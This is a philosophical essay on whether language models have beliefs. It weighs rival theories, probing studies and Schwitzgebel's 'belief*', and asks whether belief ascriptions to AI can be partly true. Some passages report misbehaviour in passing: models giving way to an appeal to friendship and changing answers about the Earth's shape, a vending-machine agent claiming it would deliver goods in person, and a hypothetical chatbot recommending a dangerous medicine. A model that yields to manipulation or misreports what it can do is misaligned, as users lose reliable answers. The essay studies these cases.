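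But a game of Othello is simpler than the world. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) also doubt that pre-training alone can produce beliefs. They grant that a model's states may represent the world, but point out that representation isn't always belief. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without error, but if she believed she was one, her belief would be defective. In pre-training, a state succeeds if it helps to predict the text, whether or not the state is true. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, and Hofweber and colleagues think that this can make truth the standard of correctness for a model's states and so turn them into beliefs.

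Herrmann and Levinstein reject a similar argument because a system can track truth as a means to some other end, as people do even though evolution favoured reproduction. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still say that truth is only a means for a pre-trained model, so a useful falsehood would not be defective. The frog case is a problem for that answer, because Millikan counts the frog's state as false when there is no food, even though natural selection ultimately favours reproduction there too. If only the ultimate goal set the standard, truth would not be the standard for any evolved state, including our own beliefs.

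Training may select for something close to truth instead of truth itself. If many writers repeat that people use only ten per cent of their brains, a state that tracks what people write will predict the next word better than one that tracks the facts. Likewise, the people who rate answers can reward only what they think is true, and some prefer answers that agree with them. A state's function might therefore be to mark what is true, what people write or what raters will accept. This resembles the dispute over whether the frog's state represents food or something small, dark and moving. We could test models on sentences that have some of these properties but not others, but if training didn't distinguish between them, the state's function may be indeterminate.

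The answer affects how we should judge incoherence. A person who holds contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster isn't, because standards of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not others. On their view, a fine-tuned model that was confident in both a sentence and its negation could be irrational, while a pre-trained model in the same state might not be doing anything wrong.

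### Text and pictures

A text-only model fails Burge's test of perceptual constancy because it has no senses. It can, however, respond in the same way to very different inputs. In 2025 researchers traced some of the processing in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. This resembles recognising one size through different patterns of stimulation. But the English "large" and the French "grand" share a meaning because of how people use them, and the model has no sensory contact with anything large. If all representation depends on perception, as Burge's view suggests, nothing in such a model represents the world, however well probes can read its activations.

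Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model could learn about the causes of its text just as scientists learn about particles they can't see. They also call the objection fragile because models such as GPT-4o and Gemini take images as well as text. A picture of a cat and the word "cat" both enter a shared space of activations, so these models have a connection with cats that doesn't depend wholly on what people have written.

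A model can accept images and still lack constancy. We could test for size constancy with photographs of a disc 10 cm across, taken from 1 m and 2 m away in a room with a tiled floor. A model with size constancy would give about the same size both times, although the disc's image is twice as wide in the closer photograph. It should also make the mistakes we would expect from size constancy, such as judging that someone in the far corner of an Ames room is tiny. The test would have to use unfamiliar objects, because a model might otherwise rely on what it has read about the usual size of, for example, dinner plates.

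Even if a model passed, Burge could exclude it because, like the camera that estimates a disc's size from a single image, it has no biological function and isn't capable of behaviour. Giving the model a body would remove only the second reason. In 2023, Google's PaLM-E combined a language model with a robotic arm that could pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on a counter.

### Many cues, many uses

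Sterelny's theory focuses on how many kinds of evidence a system combines rather than on its senses, and text can provide many kinds. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 models, which had learned from text alone. The same representation worked for both cities and landmarks, and still worked when the prompt was reworded.

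*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested whether models combine evidence over a long text. Suppose a machine switches between two hidden modes and prints letters with different frequencies in each. After reading some letters, an ideal observer might give the first mode a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Statisticians call this set of probabilities a "belief state", although it need not be a belief in the ordinary sense. The study used 40 processes with hidden states, and linear probes recovered the probabilities from the activations of ordinary language models. The probes also recovered more than the models needed to predict the next token, except in a process where these probabilities add nothing to that prediction.

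Models seem to track hidden features well when the text is honest. Conversation can be what Sterelny calls a hostile environment, and some models did worse there. A cuckoo has to match several features of a reed warbler's egg to fool it, but an appeal to friendship was enough to change the October 2025 models' answers about the Earth. Newer models were harder to exploit. If the October 2025 models' activations still represented the Earth as round when their answers changed, then those models tracked its shape robustly and the failure was in their reports.

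The other half of Sterelny's account concerns how many ways a system can use the same state. In Papineau's version, the test is whether the state leads to different behaviour when combined with different motives. We could ask a model to answer honestly and then to play a liar, and edit its marker of truth each time. If the edit changed both answers, in opposite directions, the marker would be decoupled. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied something similar in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. When capable models are told that Anna believes a red cup is blue, they answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. One mechanism holds the colour, and another selects whose version the question is about.

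The researchers took the part of the activations that carried the colour Anna believed the cup to be and put it where the model was working out the cup's real colour. According to the project page for *Belief–Reality Separation*, this moved the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way to Anna's colour in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The models therefore use the same format for the believed colour and the real one. But the cup exists only in the prompt, so the experiment shows how models handle what a passage says, not what they themselves take to be true.

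Language models give a mixed result on detachment. Almost everything a text-only model represents is absent, but a word in the prompt usually triggers the representation, which makes it cued in Gärdenfors's terms. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found one clearer case of detachment. When writing a poem, the model activated features for a rhyming word before it wrote the line that would end with that word. Like the chimpanzee with its twig, it seems to have represented a result before taking the steps towards it.

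### Inference, concepts and libraries

Brandom's parrot says "red" reliably but can't infer that a red thing is coloured. Language models make such inferences constantly, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered some questions by combining facts it had stored separately. Language models also show some evidence of the recombination Evans requires. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of numbers with labelled examples of north and east only, and it could then identify south and west. It could also do this on grids of new sizes and when the researchers rotated the directions.

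Language models sometimes fail at inferences where a person would not. Berglund and colleagues found in 2024 that a model could learn that A is B without being able to say that B is A. A person who understood "is" and remembered the fact could hardly fail in that way. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that consistency doesn't improve with a model's size alone. Further training on code and mathematics improved it, but also led to more logical failures. If inference comes in degrees, these models do a great deal of it, with some odd gaps. The gaps matter more if having a concept requires being able to use it in every suitable combination.

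Davidson also requires language and the concept of belief. Models produce language fluently, and those that answer correctly about Anna's cup seem to have some grasp of false belief. Yet *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) found that models' representations of their own and others' beliefs are structured but vary with the wording of the prompt. A text-only model and a person can exchange sentences, but they don't respond to a lion they can both see, so they can't triangulate in Davidson's original sense.

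Brandom's requirement that a thinker give and ask for reasons changes how we should interpret the experiments on core beliefs. Sokol and colleagues observe that models held their position when they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they didn't, and they count this against the models having core beliefs. But Brandom expects someone who makes claims to withdraw those they can't defend. None of the models that gave way did the more sensible thing, which was to admit that it couldn't answer the sceptic but maintain that the Earth is round. Still, a model that gives way to an argument is acting more like someone who gives and asks for reasons than one that gives way to an offer of friendship, and the newer models had moved in that direction.

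Someone could accept all this and still compare a language model to a library. A library contains true sentences about the Earth, and people can learn from them, but the library believes nothing. Similarly, Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in snow carry information about wildlife, though the snow has no beliefs about it. On this view, a model's sentences could be meaningful because of the people who wrote the texts it learned from. Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of whether a model's sentences are meaningful from the question of whether it has a mind, since a person could read French aloud without understanding it and still have many beliefs.

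Lederman and Mahowald connect the two questions by arguing, as Goldstein and Levinstein report, that some kinds of output could be meaningful only if the model were a genuine speaker. A possible example is a name that a model invents for a pattern in someone's data. No earlier author used the name for that pattern, so its reference can't simply be inherited from earlier texts. If the name refers to the pattern before anybody adopts it, the model presumably helped give it that reference. A defender of the library comparison can answer that the name refers to nothing until the user adopts it, or that the model's description of the pattern, made from old words, fixes what the name means. The example therefore makes the library comparison less natural but doesn't refute it.

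### A chatbot and a dog

These standards give different verdicts on the same system, and they also disagree about how it compares with an animal.

| Standard | Dog | Text-only chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive success | Passes | Passes in many tasks, less clearly under pressure |
| States with functions | Passes | Passes if training provides functions |
| Perceptual constancy | Passes | Fails |
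| One state with several uses | Probably passes | Passes to some extent |
| Inference | Disputed | Passes often, with gaps |
| Language and the concept of belief | Fails | Has language, with a partial grasp of false belief |

As with the rat and the chess program, neither the dog nor the chatbot is closer overall to having beliefs. Giving the chatbot a camera and a robotic arm would bring it closer to the dog in perception, but the dog would remain just as far behind in language.

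"The chatbot partly believes that Paris is in France" could therefore mean that the chatbot meets one standard to some degree, as when a marker of truth is only moderately coherent. It could also mean that the chatbot meets some of a theory's requirements but not others. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this because they treat all four of their criteria as contributing to how belief-like a representation is. A representation with high accuracy and low coherence would be somewhat like a belief.

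Passing one theory's test for belief and failing another's doesn't show that the chatbot partly believes something, because the theories are rivals. If Dennett is right about belief, the chatbot's lack of perceptual constancy doesn't count against it, whereas if Burge is right, no amount of predictive success makes up for that lack. Someone who thinks each theory has an even chance of being correct should be about half confident that the chatbot believes that Paris is in France.

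## Could a belief claim about an AI be partly literal?

Being half confident that a sentence is true is different from thinking it is half true. Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed may be half confident that it came up heads, but she doesn't think "it came up heads" is half true. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald discuss interpretationism, the view that people have beliefs because beliefs explain their actual and possible behaviour well. On this view, they argue, a model's use of new names to refer to things is direct evidence that it has beliefs. Anyone who agrees, and gives interpretationism some chance of being right, should become more confident that models have beliefs. But that conclusion is about how confident we should be, and even someone who knew all the facts could still ask whether "the model believes that Paris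 is the capital of France" is partly true, or partly literal.

The sentence might be plainly true, true to some degree, true only on some ways of making "believes" more precise, or true only in some conversations. It might be true in a second sense of "believes". It might also be false but close enough to the truth for the speaker's purpose, or false but still useful.

### The case for plain truth

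The quickest argument that the sentence is plainly true starts from knowledge. Many models give the right answer when asked for the capital of France, so it is natural to say that they know it. Knowing something involves believing it, so they believe that Paris is the capital. Hofweber and colleagues consider this argument too simple because it assumes that a model has internal states of the kind that count as beliefs. People also say that a calculator knows the square root of 2, so the fact that it is natural to say a model knows something doesn't show that it has such states.

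*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives more weight to what people ordinarily say. It argues that because states such as knowledge and belief make few metaphysical demands, everyday practice gives us a reason to ascribe them to models, though further evidence could defeat that reason. It recommends more caution about consciousness. But Burge and Davidson would deny that belief is undemanding, and everyday practice can't settle that dispute.

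Another approach is to check the theories one at a time, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) does for language agents, which use a language model to act on goals and memories stored as English sentences. Fodor held that people's mental representations form a language of thought, and the paper remarks that these agents' language of thought is English. It concludes that a wide range of accounts allow such agents to have beliefs, but grants that psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the detailed workings of human psychology, may disagree.

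Figdor's literalism is relevant to the word "believes" because it holds that psychological words keep their reference when scientists extend them to new subjects. In *1. The Problem*, Figdor mentions an earlier paper in which she argued that verbs are suited to this kind of extension in ways that words for objects are not. We can say that an aeroplane flies, for example, without calling it a bird. Her evidence includes a mathematical model of decision-making that fits both fruit flies and people. Similar evidence for the Paris sentence would be a successful model of how people form and revise beliefs that also closely fitted a language model.

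Figdor's examples come from biology, but she says this restriction is empirical and may be temporary, given advances in artificial intelligence. Literalism is also limited to what New Books Network's *Carrie Figdor, "Pieces of Mind"* calls regimented scientific contexts. It could therefore apply to the Paris sentence in a paper about a model's activations, though the sentence could be literal there and still be false. It has little bearing on the same sentence in a conversation between two users.

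A verb's ordinary meaning may also restrict how far we can extend it. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly, but not that submarines swim. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin 2026) draws a similar distinction between "deep" and "shallow" psychological concepts. A deep concept applies only to systems with particular internal mechanisms. Mental imagery is a fairly deep concept. Some people who report having no mental images still do well on tasks that others solve by rotating objects in their minds, and we say that they manage without imagery rather than that they have another kind of it. Shevlin thinks belief is shallower. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we don't ask how her brain produces this behaviour before saying she believes that eating meat is wrong.

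Schwitzgebel supports the shallow reading with an imaginary case. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons just as she does, but has a very different internal architecture, so somebody proposes that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. Schwitzgebel points out that we would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and that this word would be more useful than either of the narrower ones. The example is a good reason not to reject the Paris sentence just because a model's internal workings are strange. But Jordan has feelings, so the example doesn't show that a system without them would have beliefs.

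We also need to know what "the model" refers to. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that people use "large language model" both for a program that models the distribution of words and for the larger system built around it. Shanahan thinks belief is closely tied to behaviour, and the program does nothing until somebody embeds it in a system such as a chatbot. Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. If he is right, the Paris sentence could be false because it names the wrong subject, even if something in the conversation does believe that Paris is the capital.

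### Partly true, or true in some conversations

If a model did everything that someone who believes Paris is the capital of France would do, but had no experiences, it would be an in-between believer at best on Schwitzgebel's account. Whether the sentence "The model believes that Paris is the capital of France" would be partly true depends on what "believes" requires, and Schwitzgebel and Krzysztof Posłajko disagree about this.

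In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Posłajko argues that the ordinary concept of belief requires stored internal states that cause what people do. If there are no such states, he thinks, belief ascriptions can still be true and useful, but the concept is misleading and needs revision. One argument for his reading is that people say someone acted "because" of a belief. Schwitzgebel replies that a glass can break because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition. He suspects the ordinary concept has conflicting strands, some treating beliefs as stored causes and others as patterns of disposition. If so, we could choose on practical grounds which way to make it more precise.

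On Schwitzgebel's view, the Paris sentence might be true if "believes" requires only certain behaviour, but false if it also requires experience. A supervaluationist who accepted both readings would say the sentence is neither true nor false. A degree theorist might say it is partly true. These two theorists can agree on everything about the model, so evidence about the model alone can't decide between them. But if speakers still disagree or hesitate after learning all the relevant facts about the model, that is evidence that the meaning of "believes" is unsettled.

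The phrase "partly literal" best fits the degree theorist's reading, on which the sentence is true to some degree in its ordinary meaning. The supervaluationist can use the phrase only in a weaker sense, because the sentence is true on some acceptable ways of making the word precise but is not itself true.

A sentence like "The model believes Paris is the capital of France" may be true in some conversations and false in others, rather than partly true in all of them. An engineer deciding whether a model needs a reference book could say that it believes this. She could then deny it at a seminar on consciousness and say she hadn't changed her mind. If her standard for belief had changed between the two conversations, as contextualists suggest, both her claim and her denial were completely true.

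Shanahan describes another sort of gradation, in which it becomes increasingly appropriate to speak of belief without caveats as systems built on language models become more sophisticated. A basic chatbot is closer to the things we usually say have beliefs than a program that only assigns probabilities is, but he thinks its "beliefs" still need caveats. A claim can need fewer caveats without being truer, just as the instruction "turn left at the church" needs fewer caveats in a village with one church than in a town with several, but is no truer there.

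### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's term "belief\*" lets us talk about a model's dispositions without deciding whether it has experiences. He proposes that a language model believes\* something if it meets roughly these conditions:

1. It consistently outputs the claim, or something similar, when someone asks about it directly.
2. It often outputs the claim when it is relevant to something else the model is producing.
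3. It rarely outputs a denial of the claim, or a statement of ignorance about it.
4. When the claim and the model's other beliefs\* clearly imply something important to its answer, it usually outputs that implication or enters a state that makes it easier to do so later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against the claim.

He deliberately leaves the conditions imprecise. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave its atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought it was probably wrong to ascribe a belief\* about the matter to such a model, but that models' answers about Paris were stable and well enough connected by inference to count.

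The fifth condition is the hardest for the Paris example to meet. Every model that Sokol and colleagues tested changed its answer about Madrid at least once without being given any evidence against it. If models do the same with Paris, a strict reading of the condition would exclude the belief\*. Schwitzgebel recommends a looser reading, on which an ascription only has to be good enough in the respects that matter for the purpose. So someone planning a school quiz could ascribe the belief\*, while someone designing a system that has to withstand manipulation might refuse.

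Chalmers has a similar term, "quasi-belief", and argues that the language models we talk to are at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists, whom Chalmers calls interpretivists, define belief itself this way. Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-belief, so someone who rejects interpretivism can still agree that a model has quasi-beliefs. In response to worries about unstable behaviour, he says that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to succeed, even if a model has no quasi-beliefs about subjects on which it is inconsistent.

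Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person using it. To him, the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like a difference of degree. Chalmers could reply that this interpretation soon fails to predict what ELIZA does, or he could accept it, since quasi-desire is meant to require little. Congdon also thinks that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. That seems right for some questions about the model, but Chalmers never says that the two exclude each other, and if interpretivism is true, every quasi-belief is a belief.

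Researchers sometimes set aside the same questions without using a new word. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) represents an AI's beliefs as a causal model, and says it uses common-sense concepts in a precise way, without committing itself to "mind" or "consciousness". A reader could take this as a technical definition or as one way of making the ordinary word more precise. On the first reading, "the AI believes this" would be true in a separate, technical sense, while on the second it might be true in the ordinary sense. We could find out which reading was intended by asking the researchers whether they would withdraw the sentence if someone showed that ordinary belief requires consciousness.

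"The model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France" may be completely true, but that doesn't make the sentence without the asterisk partly literal, because the two sentences ascribe different properties. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Figdor opposes using separate words for humans and nonhumans because they would hide deep continuities and risk creating a new hierarchy with people at the top. Her criticism applies less to Chalmers's term "quasi-belief", since people have quasi-beliefs too, than to the claim that models have "only" quasi-beliefs.

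Figdor also criticises the idea that nonhumans have weakened versions of human capacities. This idea requires matching up three scales, of word senses, properties and systems, with humans at the top of each. She compares it to saying that a mantis shrimp's vision is inferior to ours as well as different. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, two capacities can be similar without either being a lesser version of the other. A model's state might therefore be similar to belief without being a partial belief, in which case calling the Paris sentence partly true would be misleading.

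### Loose talk and useful falsehoods

It is normal to say that a lecture starts at three when it starts at 3.02, and someone who says so will usually admit, if pressed, that strictly speaking it starts at 3.02. Engineers may talk about belief in the same way. If an engineer says "strictly speaking, it doesn't believe anything" when pressed, that suggests she was speaking loosely, whereas "by that standard, no" suggests that her standard has changed. Loose talk is false but close to a truth, such as that the model reliably gives the right answer, and being close to a truth doesn't make it partly literal.

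A sentence can also be useful without being close to the truth, like the electrician's remark about what lightning wants. Shevlin compares three frameworks by asking whether AI systems have mental states and whether it is appropriate to ascribe such states to them. On the "mindless machines" view, the answer to both questions is no. On the "mere roleplay" view, models have no mental states, but we can sensibly talk as though they did, as we do with characters in a play. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, which he develops, at least some ascriptions of belief and desire may be both appropriate and true.

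People often support the first view by saying that a model is only predicting the next token. Shevlin replies that we can describe the same system at several levels. A full account of how nerve cells detect temperature, for example, wouldn't show that nobody feels cold. He is more sympathetic to the roleplay view. Models talk about their inner states because they learned from people who do, so a model saying it believes something is weak evidence that it does. For instance, a version of Claude that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

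Shevlin nevertheless thinks that the roleplay view doesn't fully explain why a model's character behaves coherently. An actor's real beliefs and intentions explain a character's coherence, but if the model has none, something else must explain it. One possibility is that the model combines patterns from human writing. Shevlin thinks this explanation fits models that have only been through pre-training, which often drift between personalities, better than it fits chatbots that keep to one character while they take in new information and work with other systems.

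This is a good reason to think something in the model keeps track of what the character would believe. But a novelist can keep track of a murderer's beliefs without sharing them. To rule out mere roleplay, we would need evidence that the model relies on its internal state about Paris across different roles, including when it plays someone who thinks the capital of France is Lyon.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a different reason to treat talk about models as pretence. Their argument has two premises:

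1. The outputs of a language model have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meanings.

To support the first premise, they imagine Sita saying "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say her statement was false, so what she meant by "bat" seems to depend on her intention, even though her hearers would more naturally take the word to mean the sports equipment. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that her concept of the animal led her to use the word.

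Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by pointing out that a model breaks text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, and that training rewards it only for predicting tokens. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment. That is true only of the vector a model starts with, because in later layers the activations for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that any set of vectors has countless possible interpretations, but they then need a theory of content that includes brains and excludes models, because patterns of firing in a brain also have countless possible interpretations.

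Mandelkern and Linzen question the first premise. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. She knows nothing else about Peano, yet she has said something false about him. They argue that she can refer to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him, and that models could refer in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy has at least an implicit intention to use the name as the website did. The dispute is then about how minimal such an intention can be.

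Even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that the Paris sentence is false. A dog can't say anything meaningful about a cat in a tree, but it might still have a belief about the cat. Their defense of the second premise threatens the sentence more directly, because in it they also deny that models acquire concepts or any information about the world from their training.

To explain why a model's outputs seem meaningful, they imagine an ant leaving a trail in the sand that looks like an English sentence. A passer-by could read the trail, but only by pretending that a competent speaker had written it. They call what she reads into the trail "ersatz meaning", and think that people do much the same with a model's outputs. The pretence can be useful, since a model trained on true statements about Paris will often produce strings that lead readers to true beliefs. If the Paris sentence is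 useful only in this way, it isn't literal at all.

### From 0.4 intentional to 0.4 true

Shevlin suggests that belief varies along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in inference, and how much feeling comes with it. He draws a comparison with human delusions, such as Capgras delusion, in which people are convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative but don't work out what else would have to be true. The philosopher Andy Egan has suggested that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagination. Shevlin thinks this approach would let us say that models have beliefs or belief-like states, while still distinguishing them from both people and chess computers.

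Suppose we reduce such a profile to a single number, and a model has intentionality to degree 0.4. We can't conclude that the Paris sentence is 0.4 true, partly because the number describes the whole system, while the sentence is about a single belief. An ordinary adult has intentionality to degree 1 but may have no idea what the capital of France is.

If we use a number for the particular state instead, the inference still depends on how "believes" works. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, when the average at his age is 102 to 109 cm. If we counted 200 cm as a height of 1, Malik's height would be 0.65, but "Malik is tall" wouldn't be 0.65 true. It would be true in a conversation about five-year-olds and false in one about adults.

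"Believes" could have a cut-off too, which might be sharp or gradual. Let d be the degree to which a state is like a belief. Suppose that the sentence is completely false up to a, completely true from b upwards, and rises evenly in between. Its degree of truth t between a and b is then

t = (d − a)/(b − a).

For a state with d = 0.4, the results vary widely:

| How "believes" works | Truth of the sentence at 0.4 |
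|---|---|
| Any degree above 0 is enough | 1 |
| Sharp cut-off at 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradual cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Truth rises evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Only degree 1 is enough | 0 |

Only the fourth rule supports the inference, so anyone who makes the inference needs evidence that "believes" follows that rule. That evidence would have to come from how people's willingness to apply the word changes as a state gains the features of belief, not from measurements of the model. Even then, we would need to separate judgments that a sentence is partly true from doubt about whether it is true. On the first and last rules, the model could be partly intentional without the sentence ever being partly true.

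### Trust, blame and the missing asterisk

Calling a belief claim "partly true" leaves open which part of the belief is present. Suppose two robots fetch medicine in a nursing home, and the claim "it believes the pills are in the second drawer" is, on some scale, half true of each. One always goes to that drawer at the right time and searches elsewhere if somebody has moved the pills, but it has no experiences. The other, if such a thing is possible, feels sure about the drawer but often goes to the wrong one. A patient who needs the pills should rely on the first. The claim is equally true of both robots, so its degree of truth can't explain why the first is more reliable.

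We can rely on something, such as a thermometer, without it believing anything. Trusting what someone tells us requires more. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's outputs aren't testimony, though people may still gain knowledge by relying on them. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, concludes that even a generous interpretation gives models only a limited range of mental states. A model could therefore have beliefs but lack the concern for a listener that we expect from a friend who gives advice.

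Blame also depends on more than belief. It can come in degrees, since we usually blame people less if they couldn't understand what they were doing. But a child who lies may be certain that her statement is false and still deserve less blame because she only partly understands why lying is wrong. Reducing a model's blame to 0.4 because it is only 0.4 true that it has the relevant belief would therefore base blame on the wrong thing. Shevlin thinks institutions may reasonably decide whether a model has engaged in deceit by looking for stable patterns of behaviour across many situations, but warns that these judgements may not support the kind of trust appropriate to full moral agents.

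Leaving out an asterisk can hide the missing steps. Consider this argument:

1. The model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France.
2. It told a user that the capital is Lyon.
3. Anyone who says something she believes to be false, in order to mislead, is lying.
4. So the model lied.

The asterisk shows that the first premise concerns belief\* and the third concerns belief, a difference that is easy to miss without it. The argument also needs evidence that the model told the user something, in the ordinary sense of "told", and intended to mislead, but a reader who has already accepted that the model has a belief may not ask for that evidence.

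"The model quasi-believes that Paris is the capital" is true, by definition, if we can interpret the model's behaviour in that way. If we drop "quasi", the same evidence supports the sentence only if interpretivism is the right theory of belief. People can also wrongly treat "quasi" as a denial of real belief. Saying that a model has quasi-beliefs leaves open whether it has real ones, so it can't show that models don't have real beliefs.

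Schwitzgebel expects people to stop pronouncing the asterisk, because it is awkward and robots will make talk of belief hard to avoid. The word "believe" may eventually change its meaning, so that "robots believe things" becomes literally true in the new sense. We would then need another word to ask whether robots have the experiences that he thinks are part of belief now. The change wouldn't show that the sentence was true beforehand.

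Leaving out the asterisk does no harm for many purposes. If an engineer says a coding agent believes it is writing for Linux, her colleagues will know which commands to expect. But if a newspaper reports that a company's chatbot knew a medicine was dangerous and recommended it anyway, readers may infer that the chatbot understood the danger and didn't care. The reporter may have evidence only that the chatbot gave the correct warning in other conversations.
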